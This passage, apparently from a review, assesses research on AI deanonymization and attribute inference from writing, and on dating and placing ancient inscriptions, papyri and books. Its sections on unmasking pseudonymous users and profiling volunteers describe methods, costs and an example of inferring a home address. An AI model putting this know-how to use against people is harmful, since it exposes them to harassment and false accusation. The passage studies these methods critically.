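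Those 5,000 users are too few to support an estimate for matches that rare. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.06%, which would make precision 1.5% instead of 90%. If one account in 100 had a match, precision in the same worst case would be about 60%, so there is much better evidence that the system is useful for moderately rare matches.

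The agent with web search has no confidence threshold to adjust, and it gave a wrong name for 7% of the Hacker News users. If it made wrong guesses at that rate on 1,000 accounts, only 100 of which belonged to people it could possibly find, it would produce about 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones. The run would cost $1,000 to $4,000, and the operator would still have to work out which names were correct.

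This assumes that wrong guesses are as common for people who are hard to find as for people who are easy to find. Lermen and colleagues argue that they should be, since a well-calibrated system has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average user. Wen and Li's results support this. Averaged over the systems tested, confident answers correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, who share their credits with large casts. With precision of 90% for professors and 48% for actors, that works out to about six wrong names per 100 interviews in both groups. Precision was lower for actors because so few of them were named correctly.

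### Facts, style and memory

These systems rely far more on what people disclose than on how they write. In the before-and-after test, the models that chose and ranked the matches received only lists of traits, not the comments themselves. The lists left out general qualities of tone, such as sarcasm or swearing, because too many users share them. In the LinkedIn test, one side of each comparison was a career summary. Style could realistically have helped only in the film test, where a model processed the full text of the reviews before confirming a match.

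Wen and Li's interviews, although built for another purpose, are even clearer evidence that people can be identified without their writing style. A language model wrote every word, so the interviewees' own style was absent, yet the best systems still named nearly half of them. Disguising one's prose would therefore do little against this kind of search.

Style can still help in some cases. Ko and colleagues describe an agent that linked a scientist's interview to a public profile because both expressed the same research philosophy in nearly the same words. Lermen and colleagues suggest adding style embeddings to a system like theirs, but nobody has yet measured how much this would help. Style embeddings would probably help most in identifying people who write a lot but reveal few facts about themselves.

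Some of the success may come from the models remembering their training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that AI companies train on Reddit and Hacker News, but argue that memory can't be the whole explanation because the systems did better when the models reasoned for longer. This argument is weak because Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps a model recall slightly familiar writers without any search.

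Wen and Li tested the models' memory by switching off web search. Three openly downloadable Chinese models still named between 15% and 28% of the people. Two of them were also among the five best systems with search. In about half of the interviews these two identified with search, they used the right name in a query before any search result contained it, so the web only confirmed a guess. Blocking access to a person's web pages would therefore not always protect them.

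### Whether practical obscurity has ended

In US law, "practical obscurity" is the protection that information gets from being hard to collect, even when all of it is public. Lermen and colleagues conclude that it no longer protects pseudonymous users, and that pseudonymity "does not provide meaningful protection online". Their main argument is about the effort required. A skilled person could have found the same clues, but would have needed hours for each account, so few accounts were worth investigating.

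A reader commenting on *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026), a security blog post, drew a narrower conclusion. The reader argued that the systems automate ordinary detective work, so people who already took great care are probably about as safe as before, and the change affects people whom nobody would have paid to investigate. Lermen and colleagues partly agree. In their summary, they advise users to ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts, because if so, an AI agent probably could too.

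The results better support the narrower conclusion. The system identified most people who had written at length about their work and lives, but very few of those who had discussed a single film. Ko and colleagues got similar results with ChatGPT conversations. They picked the 30 most relevant to privacy from 1,916 sessions, and their agent identified one person from a group of at most 12 possible users. It narrowed most of the others only to a broad group. Ko and colleagues say such case studies can't establish how often people could be identified in practice.

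Digital Watch's *Hackers can use AI to de-anonymise social media accounts* reports experts' concern that a mistaken link could implicate an innocent person. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results but the model chose somebody else, it named a specific individual in 82% of cases.

The models in the February study are about a year old, and newer ones are much better at identifying people. Wen and Li compared several on 143 interviews that at least one system had already solved. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42% of the people when it could search the web, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, named 95%. Ko and colleagues also reran the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 users. Given only two of a person's ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5.

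Several of the same researchers published *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* in December 2026. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier research more cautiously, writing that language models can erode "some aspects of practical obscurity in specific settings", but they present stronger evidence on cost. They asked agents and professional investigators intrusive questions about the families, relationships and locations of consenting volunteers. The agents did as well at one eighteenth of the cost, about $16 compared with nearly $300 according to a Chinese press report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026).

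The agents also wrote long dossiers on about 140 people. The 89 who read and rated theirs scored them 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. One agent worked out a volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. Because the agents were investigating known people, the experiment shows how cheaply someone could investigate an account's owner once they had a name, but not how often an agent could unmask an anonymous account.

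## Inference tests: where a writer lives and other personal traits

An investigator who can't name a writer can still try to infer the writer's traits from the text, which may narrow the search a lot. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that traits such as location, gender and date of birth are together enough to uniquely identify half of the US population. A correct guess can also do harm without a name, for instance by revealing the writer's city to a harasser.

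### Clues to a place

Dialect words are one clue to where someone lives. Philadelphians use "jawn" for almost any object, and an Irish writer may call an airing cupboard a "hot press". Spelling can suggest a country, though Canadians combine the British "colour" with the American "organize". Local references are often more precise. In an example from Staab and colleagues, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, identified a commuter's city as Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with that city.

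Posting times also help show where a writer lives. An account that posts nothing from 14:00 to 21:00 GMT each day could well belong to someone asleep in eastern Australia. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes a model that uses Reddit users' words, forums and posting times to estimate where they live. It first separates Americans from everyone else, then picks a US state or one of four world regions. If the evidence for a state or region is weak, it keeps only the first classification.

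Several weak clues can together suggest where a writer lives and how old they are. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a writer mentions traffic near "the Industrial Area", crowds before the sunset prayer and the price of karak, a spiced tea, and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The paper infers that the writer is in Doha, Qatar, and is 28 to 33 years old. The age is less certain than it looks, because it assumes the writer was between 12 and 17 in 2010. A writer who was seven then could also have watched the Games after school, and would now be 23.

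### Measuring the error in kilometres

Older systems learned such clues from social media users whose posts carried map coordinates. Rahimi, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *A Neural Model for User Geolocation and Lexical Dialectology*, divided the locations of 429,000 US Twitter users into 256 regions and trained a small network to choose a region from each user's words. The network learned some dialect and a lot of local knowledge. The words it linked most closely to Philadelphia included the dialect word "jawn", but also "septa", the local transport authority, and "phillies", the baseball team.

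Researchers score these systems by the distance between the predicted and true locations. They usually report the median error, the mean error and the share of users placed within 161 km (100 miles). If a system places five people 5, 20, 90, 300 and 4,000 km from their homes, three of the five are within 161 km and the median error is 90 km, but the single 4,000 km error raises the mean to 883 km.

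In *A Hierarchical Location Prediction Neural Network for Twitter User Geolocation*, Huang and Carley (2019) trained a network to predict a user's country and then their city, with a penalty for cities outside the predicted country. For North America, it predicted a state or province first.

| Test users | Information used | Within 161 km | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Tweets only | 57.1% | 90 km | 517 km |
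| North America | Tweets, profile and contacts | 72.7% | 28 km | 323 km |
| Worldwide | Tweets only | 40.1% | 299 km | 1,048 km |
| Worldwide | Tweets, profile and contacts | 68.4% | 6 km | 610 km |

The rows that use only tweets are the fairer measure of inference from writing, since Twitter profiles have a field where users can state where they live. Each user's "true" location was where they sent their first tweet with coordinates, so a person who first shared their location on holiday would count as living at their holiday destination.

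### What GPT-4 inferred from Reddit comments

These networks needed training data from hundreds of thousands of users with known locations. Staab and colleagues showed that general language models could infer location and seven other traits without special training.

The researchers took 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote from 2012 to early 2016, choosing forums where people tend to reveal things about themselves. They read each profile, recorded any traits they could infer and rated how certain they were. They could see which forum each comment came from, and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, then gave nine models the comments without the forum names. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The first guess of the smallest model, Llama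 2 7B, matched 51% of the time.

| Trait | Labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age (within five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time for sex and almost never for a city. But the labels were careful readers' judgements, not confirmed facts, and two readers agreed on only 222 of the 246 traits that both had labelled with reasonable certainty. More importantly, the test included a trait only if a person had been able to infer it. The 86% for location therefore means that GPT-4 usually found the place when the comments gave it away. It did so for about 200 of the 520 users, or 38%, and the test did not measure how often it would invent a location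 for the rest.

Deleting the obvious clues only partly hid writers' personal traits. After a commercial tool had removed names of places, organisations, events and dates, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right. Across the five traits that the tool covered, its accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, and from nine correct answers out of 13 to eight on the hardest. GPT-4 inferred traits at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers.

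In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) ran a test with better labels, using 208 Reddit users who had declared their age and sex in the tag beside their username. They removed comments that stated either one directly. Their system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right about age 80.8% of the time and about sex 88.5% of the time. Giving the model a person's whole history, as Staab and colleagues had done, worked better when the history was short enough. On the 143 users that every method could handle, this was right 94.8% of the time across both traits, compared with 85.3% for the new system. The scoring was generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models can probably do better.

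The new system also cites the posts behind each inference, typically about 3% of a person's history. Given only those posts, GPT-4o recovered the trait 52% of the time. Given the same number of random posts, it recovered the trait 7.5% of the time and presumably often gave no answer. People could therefore reveal much less about themselves by editing a few posts, if they knew which ones.

### Dialect without local references

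Location is much harder to infer when a text contains no local facts. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) generated the same conversations in nine national varieties of English, changing only vocabulary, spelling and grammar under rules that native speakers had checked. The best models named the right variety about 70% of the time. Random guessing would score 11%, or slightly more because short conversations can fit several varieties.

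Results varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, recognised Canadian English only 33% of the time and called it American almost as often. Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, labelled 69% of the Canadian conversations American. Training can help. A small model trained on the generated conversations correctly classified about 90% of new single-exchange ones, but only 58% of real texts from six countries. For transcribed speech, *Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects like a Linguist?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on Swiss German beat general language models at choosing between two dialects.

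### Age, gender and native language

A 2018 PAN contest asked participants to infer people's gender from 100 tweets each. The best program was right 82.2% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Staab and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a sample of the same size from the contest's training data, and it got 90.2% right without any training on the task.

Scores are far lower when people haven't written much about themselves. Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, gave models about 200 words by one podcast speaker and 20 utterances by another, and asked whether the two shared a trait. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-5-mini scored 0.77 for accent (North American or not), 0.67 for sex and 0.56 for age group. When both speakers came from the same episode, which limits how much the topic can help a model, the scores for accent and sex fell to 0.70 and 0.61. The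 age result is hard to interpret because the age labels came from software that judged the speakers' voices, and human listeners agreed with it only 64% of the time.

Native language leaves traces even in the writing of fluent speakers. In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) gave a classifier English comments by Reddit users who were not among its candidate authors, so every answer was wrong. When the writer was not a native speaker of English, the classifier picked another non-native speaker more often than a native one, although random guesses would have picked each group equally often. This evidence is indirect because the classifier's task was to identify a person, not a native language.

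### Which answer the seventeen-year-old wrote

Language models also judge age from style, and this can go badly wrong. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three handwritten answers to an extra question in a college biology exam: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, saying that happiness has "numerous interpretations", while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets.

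In July 2026, Lee asked six models to match the answers to the three writers' ages and genders, and repeated the test with the answers in different orders. Random matching would get a third of the labels right. In a separate test, the models estimated each writer's age without a list. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as correct if it was within three years or gave a range that included 17.

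| Model | Labels correct | Average stated confidence | 17-year-old's answer matched correctly | 17-year-old's age estimated correctly without a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

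The bottom three models did no better than guessing, and usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Claude Fable 5 did very well with the list and poorly without it, so it probably succeeded partly by elimination. Its accuracy also fell from 94% to 69% when Lee said the answers came from "a community-college biology final". Reminding the models that people adapt their writing to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but didn't help the bottom three.

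The models' stated confidence was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's confidence rose slightly with accuracy, but Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), by contrast, inferences about Reddit users agreed with human judgement 85% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 100% at the top two. The Reddit users had often discussed their work or health, whereas the exam answers offered little besides tone. A model's confidence may therefore be informative when the text contains personal facts but misleading when the model is judging style.

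Lee then told the models the true labels and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of 114 and opening 108 by thanking the user. Yet it had been the least accurate and most confident model. Each run started afresh, so the test can't show whether the model would have done better after diagnosing its mistakes, but a fluent account of a mistake is weak evidence of good judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes refused to match the answers, in some cases objecting that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous sample.

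Three texts on one topic are too few to show how often models misjudge age in general, and repeating the test measures only how consistently they misread these three texts. Lee picked a case where the youngest writer was the most formal. People might make the same mistake, but Lee didn't test them.

### How a stereotype can raise accuracy

Models assume that formal writers are adults, perhaps because that is often correct. If adults wrote 80 of 100 formal comments and teenagers wrote the other 20, a program that always answered "adult" would be right 80% of the time but wrong about every teenager. A program that classified 75% of each group correctly would score only 75% overall, so a comparison of overall accuracy would rank it lower even though it recognised most of the teenagers.

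Oh and colleagues found a similar effect with dialects. Because short conversations often fit several varieties of English, a model can score well by favouring American or British without recognising either. The smaller models did worse on longer conversations, which contain more evidence but usually have only one right answer. On the version of the test with the strongest dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a network) scored lower than it would have by always answering "British".

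A model can also mix stereotypes with real evidence. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model guessed a Reddit user's gender. The model cited a good clue, that the writer's group called themselves "city boys", but it also cited the writer's job as treasurer of a canoe club, on the grounds that people often see this as a male role. That stereotype would mislead the model about a woman who held the same job.

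Systems are also less accurate for some groups because they were trained on less of those groups' writing. The network that Rahimi and colleagues trained made its largest errors in states with few training users, such as Maine, Montana and Kansas. They examined 50 of its worst mistakes and found that in most of them it had placed people from the eastern United States in the west, especially in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

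Whether errors in authorship attribution fall unequally across groups depends on the test. When the true author was among 4, 8 or 16 suspects, Wyss and Overdorf found no detectable difference in error rates by gender, age or native language. When they removed the true author, the classifier tended to choose someone of the author's gender and, with 8 or 16 suspects, someone of the author's generation. This tendency to choose similar suspects was stronger for non-native speakers than for native speakers when all the non-native suspects had the same first language.

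Suppose an outsider who grew up speaking Polish sends a company an anonymous letter, and two of the 16 suspects are Polish speakers. If the classifier behaves as it did on Reddit, those two are more likely to be falsely accused than their colleagues. The company wouldn't discover this from a test in which the real author is always among the suspects.

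## Comparisons with historians: dating and placing old texts

Researchers could in principle ask a living Reddit user where they come from, but they often can't confirm when or where an ancient text was written. Many ancient inscriptions contain no usable date, many of the stones have been moved, and radiocarbon dating doesn't work on stone. Researchers therefore test neural networks by comparing their answers with the dates and places historians have given the same texts. Close agreement shows that a network can reproduce historians' judgements, which could save them a lot of work. It is weaker evidence that the network's answers are correct, because the historians may be wrong and the network has usually learned from them.

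### A date as 160 probabilities

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes Ithaca, a neural network that dates ancient Greek inscriptions, assigns them to regions and fills in missing letters. The researchers started with 178,551 transcribed inscriptions from a public database and kept 78,608 after removing duplicates, texts under 50 characters and other unsuitable entries. Historians had recorded the dates in many forms, such as "late 7th/6th" and "ca. 100 a.?". A program could turn these notes into definite ranges for only 60% of the inscriptions in the database.

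Ithaca's main part is a transformer that reads each text both as letters and as words, with a special symbol for damaged words. Its output goes to a separate small network for each task. The network for place gives a probability to each of 84 regions of the ancient Mediterranean, so a historian can see which regions are plausible besides the top one. For one inscription from the Aegean island of Amorgos, it gave the highest probability to the correct region and the next highest to neighbouring regions.

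For dates, Ithaca divides the period from 800 BC to AD 800 into 160 decades and gives each one a probability. The researchers put the historians' dates into the same form. A text that historians place between 300 and 250 BC becomes five decades with 20% each, and a text from 305 BC becomes a single decade with 100%. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to these shares by reducing a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

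Loss = Σ p log (p / q)

Here p is the historians' share for a decade, q is the network's probability for the same decade, and Σ adds up the results. Suppose the historians' range is 300 to 250 BC, which gives each of the five decades a share of 20%. If the network gives the same probabilities, every ratio is 1 and the loss is zero. If it gives 60% to the 270s and 10% to each of the other four decades, the loss is 0.33, even if the text was in fact carved in the 270s. Ithaca therefore learns to reproduce historians' uncertainty along with their dates. It can be more precise than they were only if similar texts with narrower dates lead it to favour one part of the range.

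To score a date, Assael and colleagues calculated an average date from the network's 160 probabilities and measured how far it fell outside the historians' range. If the range is 300 to 250 BC, an average of 273 BC counts as no error, 230 BC as an error of 20 years and 340 BC as an error of 40 years. Ithaca's average was 273 BC for an inscription from the island of Delos. It gave higher probabilities to dates at one end of the range, and the researchers suggest that this could help historians to narrow it. The score can't be used to test that suggestion, because every date inside the range counts as equally correct.

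### Ithaca's results on 7,811 inscriptions

Ithaca identified the right region for 70.8% of 7,811 inscriptions held out of training, and the right region was among its top three answers for 82.1%. Its mean dating error was 29.3 years and its median error was three years.

Half of Ithaca's dating errors were three years or less, so the other half must have averaged between about 56 and 59 years to raise the overall mean to 29.3. Ithaca's dates are therefore usually very close to the historians' range but sometimes wrong by many decades. Even a date inside that range can be 50 years from the truth if the range is a century wide.

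The mean can therefore change a lot from one sample to another. In *Instruction-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Text Restoration of Ancient Greek Papyri*, Cullhed (2024) ran Ithaca on 264 dated inscriptions that were also outside its training data. The median error was 4.5 years, much as before, but the mean was 48.3 years. Cullhed also adapted Llama 3.1, an openly downloadable language model from Meta, to this task, and its mean error on the same inscriptions was 55.7 years. With only 264 inscriptions, a few very bad answers could explain the difference between the two means.

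### The disputed Athenian decrees

Assael and colleagues also tested Ithaca on an ongoing debate among historians over a group of decrees about Athens' rule over its allies in the fifth century BC. The decrees use a three-stroke form of the letter sigma. According to a traditional rule, Athenian public documents with this form can't be later than 446/5 BC (an Athenian year overlapped two of ours), when a four-stroke form replaced it. But these dates fitted badly with ancient writers' accounts of Athenian policy. In 1990, researchers using laser scans and enhanced photographs confirmed that one decree with the older form, an alliance with the city of Egesta, was from 418 BC, not 458 BC. Historians have since moved other decrees to the 420s.

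The database still had the traditional dates for these decrees. Assael and colleagues removed the decrees, trained Ithaca on the remaining inscriptions and then had it date the ones they had removed. Ithaca's dates averaged 421 BC, and none was earlier than 433 BC. They differed from the newer proposals by an average of five years, compared with 27 years for the traditional dates. For the decree of Kleinias, which regulates the collection of tribute, the traditional date is 448/7 BC, the newer one is 425/4 BC, and Ithaca's was 424 BC. For a decree recording the oath of loyalty sworn by the city of Chalcis, the corresponding dates are 446/5, 424/3 and 420 BC.

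This is decent evidence for the later dates. Ithaca works from a typed transcription, so it dated the decrees to the 420s from their wording, without access to the shape of the sigma. But the evidence isn't fully independent of the historians. Removing the disputed decrees also removed some of the texts that the database had dated before 446/5 BC. With fewer early decrees left for comparison, Ithaca may have been more likely to predict a later date. The newer dates are also scholars' proposals, although physical evidence supports the one for the Egesta decree as well.

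The training texts have a similar problem, because Assael and colleagues kept the words that editors had supplied to fill gaps in the stones. An editor who believes that a broken decree is from the 420s may fill a gap with a phrase common in that decade, and Ithaca could then use the phrase as evidence for the date. The researchers discuss this risk and reply that Ithaca is "no more or less circular in its reasoning than any other scholar". That is a reasonable defence of a tool that suggests dates for a historian to consider. Because of the circularity, though, Ithaca's agreement with a historian is not a fully independent second opinion.

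### Aeneas and 23 historians

Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) introduces Aeneas, a successor to Ithaca for Latin. The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* reports that the researchers combined three databases into a collection of 176,861 inscriptions, about 5% of them with images. Aeneas estimates a date from the text alone, and a place from the text and any image. It identified the correct Roman province, out of 62, 72% of the time, and its date estimates were on average 13 years from historians' ranges.

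Aeneas also lists parallels, meaning inscriptions with similar wording, function or setting. Historians have long used parallels to date texts, but searching for exact words misses many of them. Aeneas finds them by comparing embeddings that include information about when and where each inscription was made. The style embeddings researchers use to compare living authors don't include this information.

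Ithaca's researchers had tested people's dating skills only in a restricted way, but Aeneas's researchers compared the model with historians doing something closer to their normal work. They recruited 23 people who regularly use inscriptions, from master's students to professors (Evans, 2025, *AI for the ancient world*). The participants dated, placed and restored texts from a set of 60 inscriptions under a time limit, first on their own and then with Aeneas's parallels, or with both its parallels and its predictions.

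Working alone, the historians misdated the texts by 31 years on average. With the parallels, their average error fell to 14 years, still slightly more than the 13 years for Aeneas alone. For places and missing text, historians using Aeneas did better than either the historians or Aeneas alone.

Part of the gap between 31 and 13 years probably comes from the design of the test. Historians can normally spend days on an inscription, examine the stone and read what others have written about it. The test also used the dates in the databases as the correct answers, and Aeneas had learned from thousands of other entries there, including whatever habits their editors had, such as rounding a date to a half-century.

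In *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael et al., 2025), historians found the parallels a useful starting point in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%. Their accuracy also rose, so the added confidence was justified, but it could do harm when the best available parallels for an unusual inscription are misleading.

The best-known demonstration used the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's account of his achievements, which survives on the walls of a temple in Ankara. Historians disagree about when he composed it. Aeneas gave a small peak of probability around 10 to 1 BC and a larger one around AD 10 to 20, matching the two main theories. A single average date would have hidden this. If 30% of the probability lay around 5 BC and 70% around AD 15, the average would be about AD 9, which neither theory supports.

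Yannis Assael, one of the researchers, calls this "a new way of modeling historical uncertainty" in Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*. Aeneas's estimates reflected the disagreement well but didn't settle it. They drew on official titles and monuments mentioned in the text, and historians have argued from the same clues. The Art Newspaper (2025) describes another success, in which Aeneas dated an altar from Mainz to around AD 214 and correctly placed it in the province of Germania Superior. The researchers chose to publicise both examples, so the averages over many inscriptions are a better guide to ordinary performance.

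The tests may also be easier than the problems some historians face. Charles Kuper of the University of Tennessee told The Debrief that Roman inscriptions suit such tools because so many are formulaic. Aeneas's researchers acknowledge that it may perform poorly on unconventional texts, especially those from periods or regions with few surviving inscriptions.

### Papyri and bronzes

Papyri are a harder test in some ways. Most published Greek papyri are everyday documents from Egypt, such as letters, receipts and contracts, and many survive only as scraps. Cullhed's adapted language model dated papyri with a mean error of 21.7 years and a median error of zero. The best of four models in Repushko and Chepel's *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) had a mean error of 55 years and put 67.6% of 4,681 documents in the right century.

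Cullhed, like Assael and colleagues, measured dating errors from the edge of the editors' range, while Repushko and Chepel measured them from the middle. If editors date a receipt to AD 100–200 and a model answers AD 190, the error is zero by Cullhed's measure and 40 years by Repushko and Chepel's. Repushko and Chepel also removed everything editors had added, including restored letters, accents and spaces between words, and kept near-identical documents from appearing in both the training and the test data. Cullhed's training data included versions with the editors' restorations.

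Repushko and Chepel's result is probably a better guide to how accurately models would date unpublished papyri, which are at least 90% of the total. These tend to be more fragmentary, and the best model's error on texts of fewer than 100 letters was 80 years. Repushko and Chepel deliberately used small models, so a larger one might do better.

Before any such model can date an unpublished papyrus, a person or a program has to read the handwriting. When the researchers introduced errors into 20% of the letters, the best model's dating error rose from 55 to 97 years. Handwriting-recognition software makes about as many errors on papyri, with a median of 22% in their test. Its errors reduced accuracy less than the artificial ones, probably because they come in clusters and leave more of the text intact.

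The papyri also show how an uneven collection can affect a model and its score. Of the documents in the test, 29% came from the second century AD, so always guessing that century would have scored 29%. A model trained on such a collection also learns to favour the second century when the evidence is weak. Suppose a scrap's wording is equally common in the second and fifth centuries, but the training data contains five times as many second-century papyri. A well-trained model will give odds of 5 to 1 for the second century. Those odds are sensible if the scrap came from a similar mix of papyri, but misleading if it came from an archive of mostly fifth-century documents.

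Chinese bronze inscriptions have a similar imbalance. In *BIRD*, Hua, Nguyen and Ge (2025) trained language models to date texts on ritual vessels, weapons and musical instruments from early China. The best model identified the correct dynastic period, out of four, 86.4% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a simple classifier. It was right about 67% of the time when it also had to say whether a text was early, middle or late within its period. The errors leaned towards the Western Zhou, the best-represented period. F1 scores calculated separately for each period averaged only 0.78.

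More than half of published bronze inscriptions have three characters or fewer, which is too short to contain much evidence. Early scribes often had several ways to write the same character, and the model dated texts slightly better when its training emphasised these variants. This is a rare case in which a dating system gained from something close to a writer's habits. Hua and colleagues didn't use the vessel's shape, decoration or casting method, which archaeologists treat as independent evidence of date.

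### Names, formulas and familiar authors

Most of these systems date and place texts using evidence that has little to do with style. For example, historians date one Athenian inscription, about the city's expedition to Sicily, to 414–413 BC. Ithaca dated it to 413 BC, and software that highlights influential words picked out the name of Nikias, one of the commanders, and the Greek word for "generals". A historian would use the same clues, but a network that depends on them will do worse on a private text that names nobody famous.

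Ithaca must also be using much more than a lookup of place names and people's names. Assael and colleagues asked five annotators to date and place inscriptions using only a dictionary that shows when and where ancient Greek names were common. The annotators chose the right region 21% of the time, and their dates were off by 144 years on average. A researcher could measure how much Ithaca depends on names by deleting them all from the test inscriptions and seeing how far its accuracy fell.

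The network also uses the type of document as evidence. When Assael and colleagues looked for words that often appear in correctly placed texts, they mostly found the vocabulary of records from Delphi that certify the freeing of slaves. More than 1,000 of these records survive there, many with the same legal phrases. Recognising these phrases is a very good way to identify an inscription from Delphi, but it could also lead the network to place a similar record from another city there.

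A network can also miss a clue that a person would find decisive. One of two unpublished papyri in Cullhed's test mentions the eighth year of the emperor Diocletian and the seventh of his co-emperor Maximian, which is about AD 292, but the model dated it to AD 304. It dated the other papyrus, from the fourth year of Vespasian (AD 71–72), to AD 71. The model had learned to associate texts with years but did not reliably work out what a stated year meant.

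A system that dates literary texts may also be recognising the author rather than the period. In *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras*, Alhathloul and Ahmad (2026) trained a simple network to sort samples of up to 100 words of Arabic into periods. They tested it both on authors whose other samples were in the training data and on authors who were new to the network.

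| Periods to choose from | Random guessing | Test authors also in the training data | Test authors new to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82.9% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 33% | 74.7% | 66.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 65.8% | 43.6% |
| 15 | 7% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

With five periods, the network's advantage over guessing fell from 46 percentage points to 24, so about half of its apparent skill at dating depended on having seen the same writers before. This resembles the topic confound in authorship tests, except that here the network is partly recognising the writer rather than the period. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a historian dating a work by an unknown author.

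### Modern prose, where the year is on record

Researchers who work on printed books know the true dates, because publishers recorded the year. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a date predictor on 66,000 passages from 4,325 English texts published between 1700 and 2020. They took 2,000 passages from each decade to avoid biasing the network toward any one decade. They also made sure that no author's work appeared in both the training and the test data.

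The predictor gives a probability to each of 36 ten-year bins, from 1680 to 2040. It is trained to match a bell curve centred on the true year, with a standard deviation of 15 years, so a guess one decade out is penalised much less than a guess ten decades out. Passages from 1831 to 1930 had an error of 16.7 years. This measure compares the whole set of probabilities with the true year, and it equals the distance in years when the predictor puts all the probability on one date. An error of 16.7 years is a strong result, since many of the passages were only a few sentences long.

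The predictor can use phrasing that readers would probably overlook to date a text. An 1888 medical textbook explains blood flow with the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern language model's answer to the same question used the phrase "primary driver". Both words existed in 1888, but people rarely used them together before 1960. The predictor can presumably also learn from names and subjects, but examples like this suggest that dating by language alone is possible.

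Underwood and colleagues built the predictor to judge whether language models can write convincingly as people did at a particular time. Because even genuine passages from 1880 get a spread of predicted dates, they compared each AI-written answer with genuine passages of similar length and date. On average, the predicted dates were 79 years too late for answers by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but only four years too late for those by GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model. Early and late errors can cancel out in this average, but the dates for GPT-6 Astra's answers also had almost the same spread as those for the genuine passages.

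A date predictor can't show that a text is really old, because it would probably date a recent model's imitation of an 1884 letter to about 1884. The researchers trained a separate detector to distinguish real passages from AI imitations, and it classified 88% of test passages correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 24 out of 100 for authenticity, partly because new models tend to exaggerate old-fashioned manners and add "thees" and "thous". A version of GPT-4.1 with further training scored 88. The researchers advise against giving this measure much weight because such training can raise it so easily.

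### Dating the handwriting

Dating a text by its language can at best give the date of composition, and a scribe may have made the surviving copy centuries later. Repushko and Chepel cite a first-century copy of Homer, which a text-only model would date by Homer's language. They limited their dating test to documents such as receipts and letters, which people usually composed and wrote down at the same time.

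Dating a copy requires physical evidence. Assael and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Bogacz and Mara that used a neural network to sort cuneiform tablets, the clay documents of ancient Mesopotamia, by period from three-dimensional scans. *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis* (Popović, Dhali and colleagues, 2025) describes Enoch, a system for dating the Dead Sea Scrolls, the ancient Jewish manuscripts from caves near the Dead Sea. "Writing style" in the title means handwriting, and Enoch doesn't use the wording of the texts.

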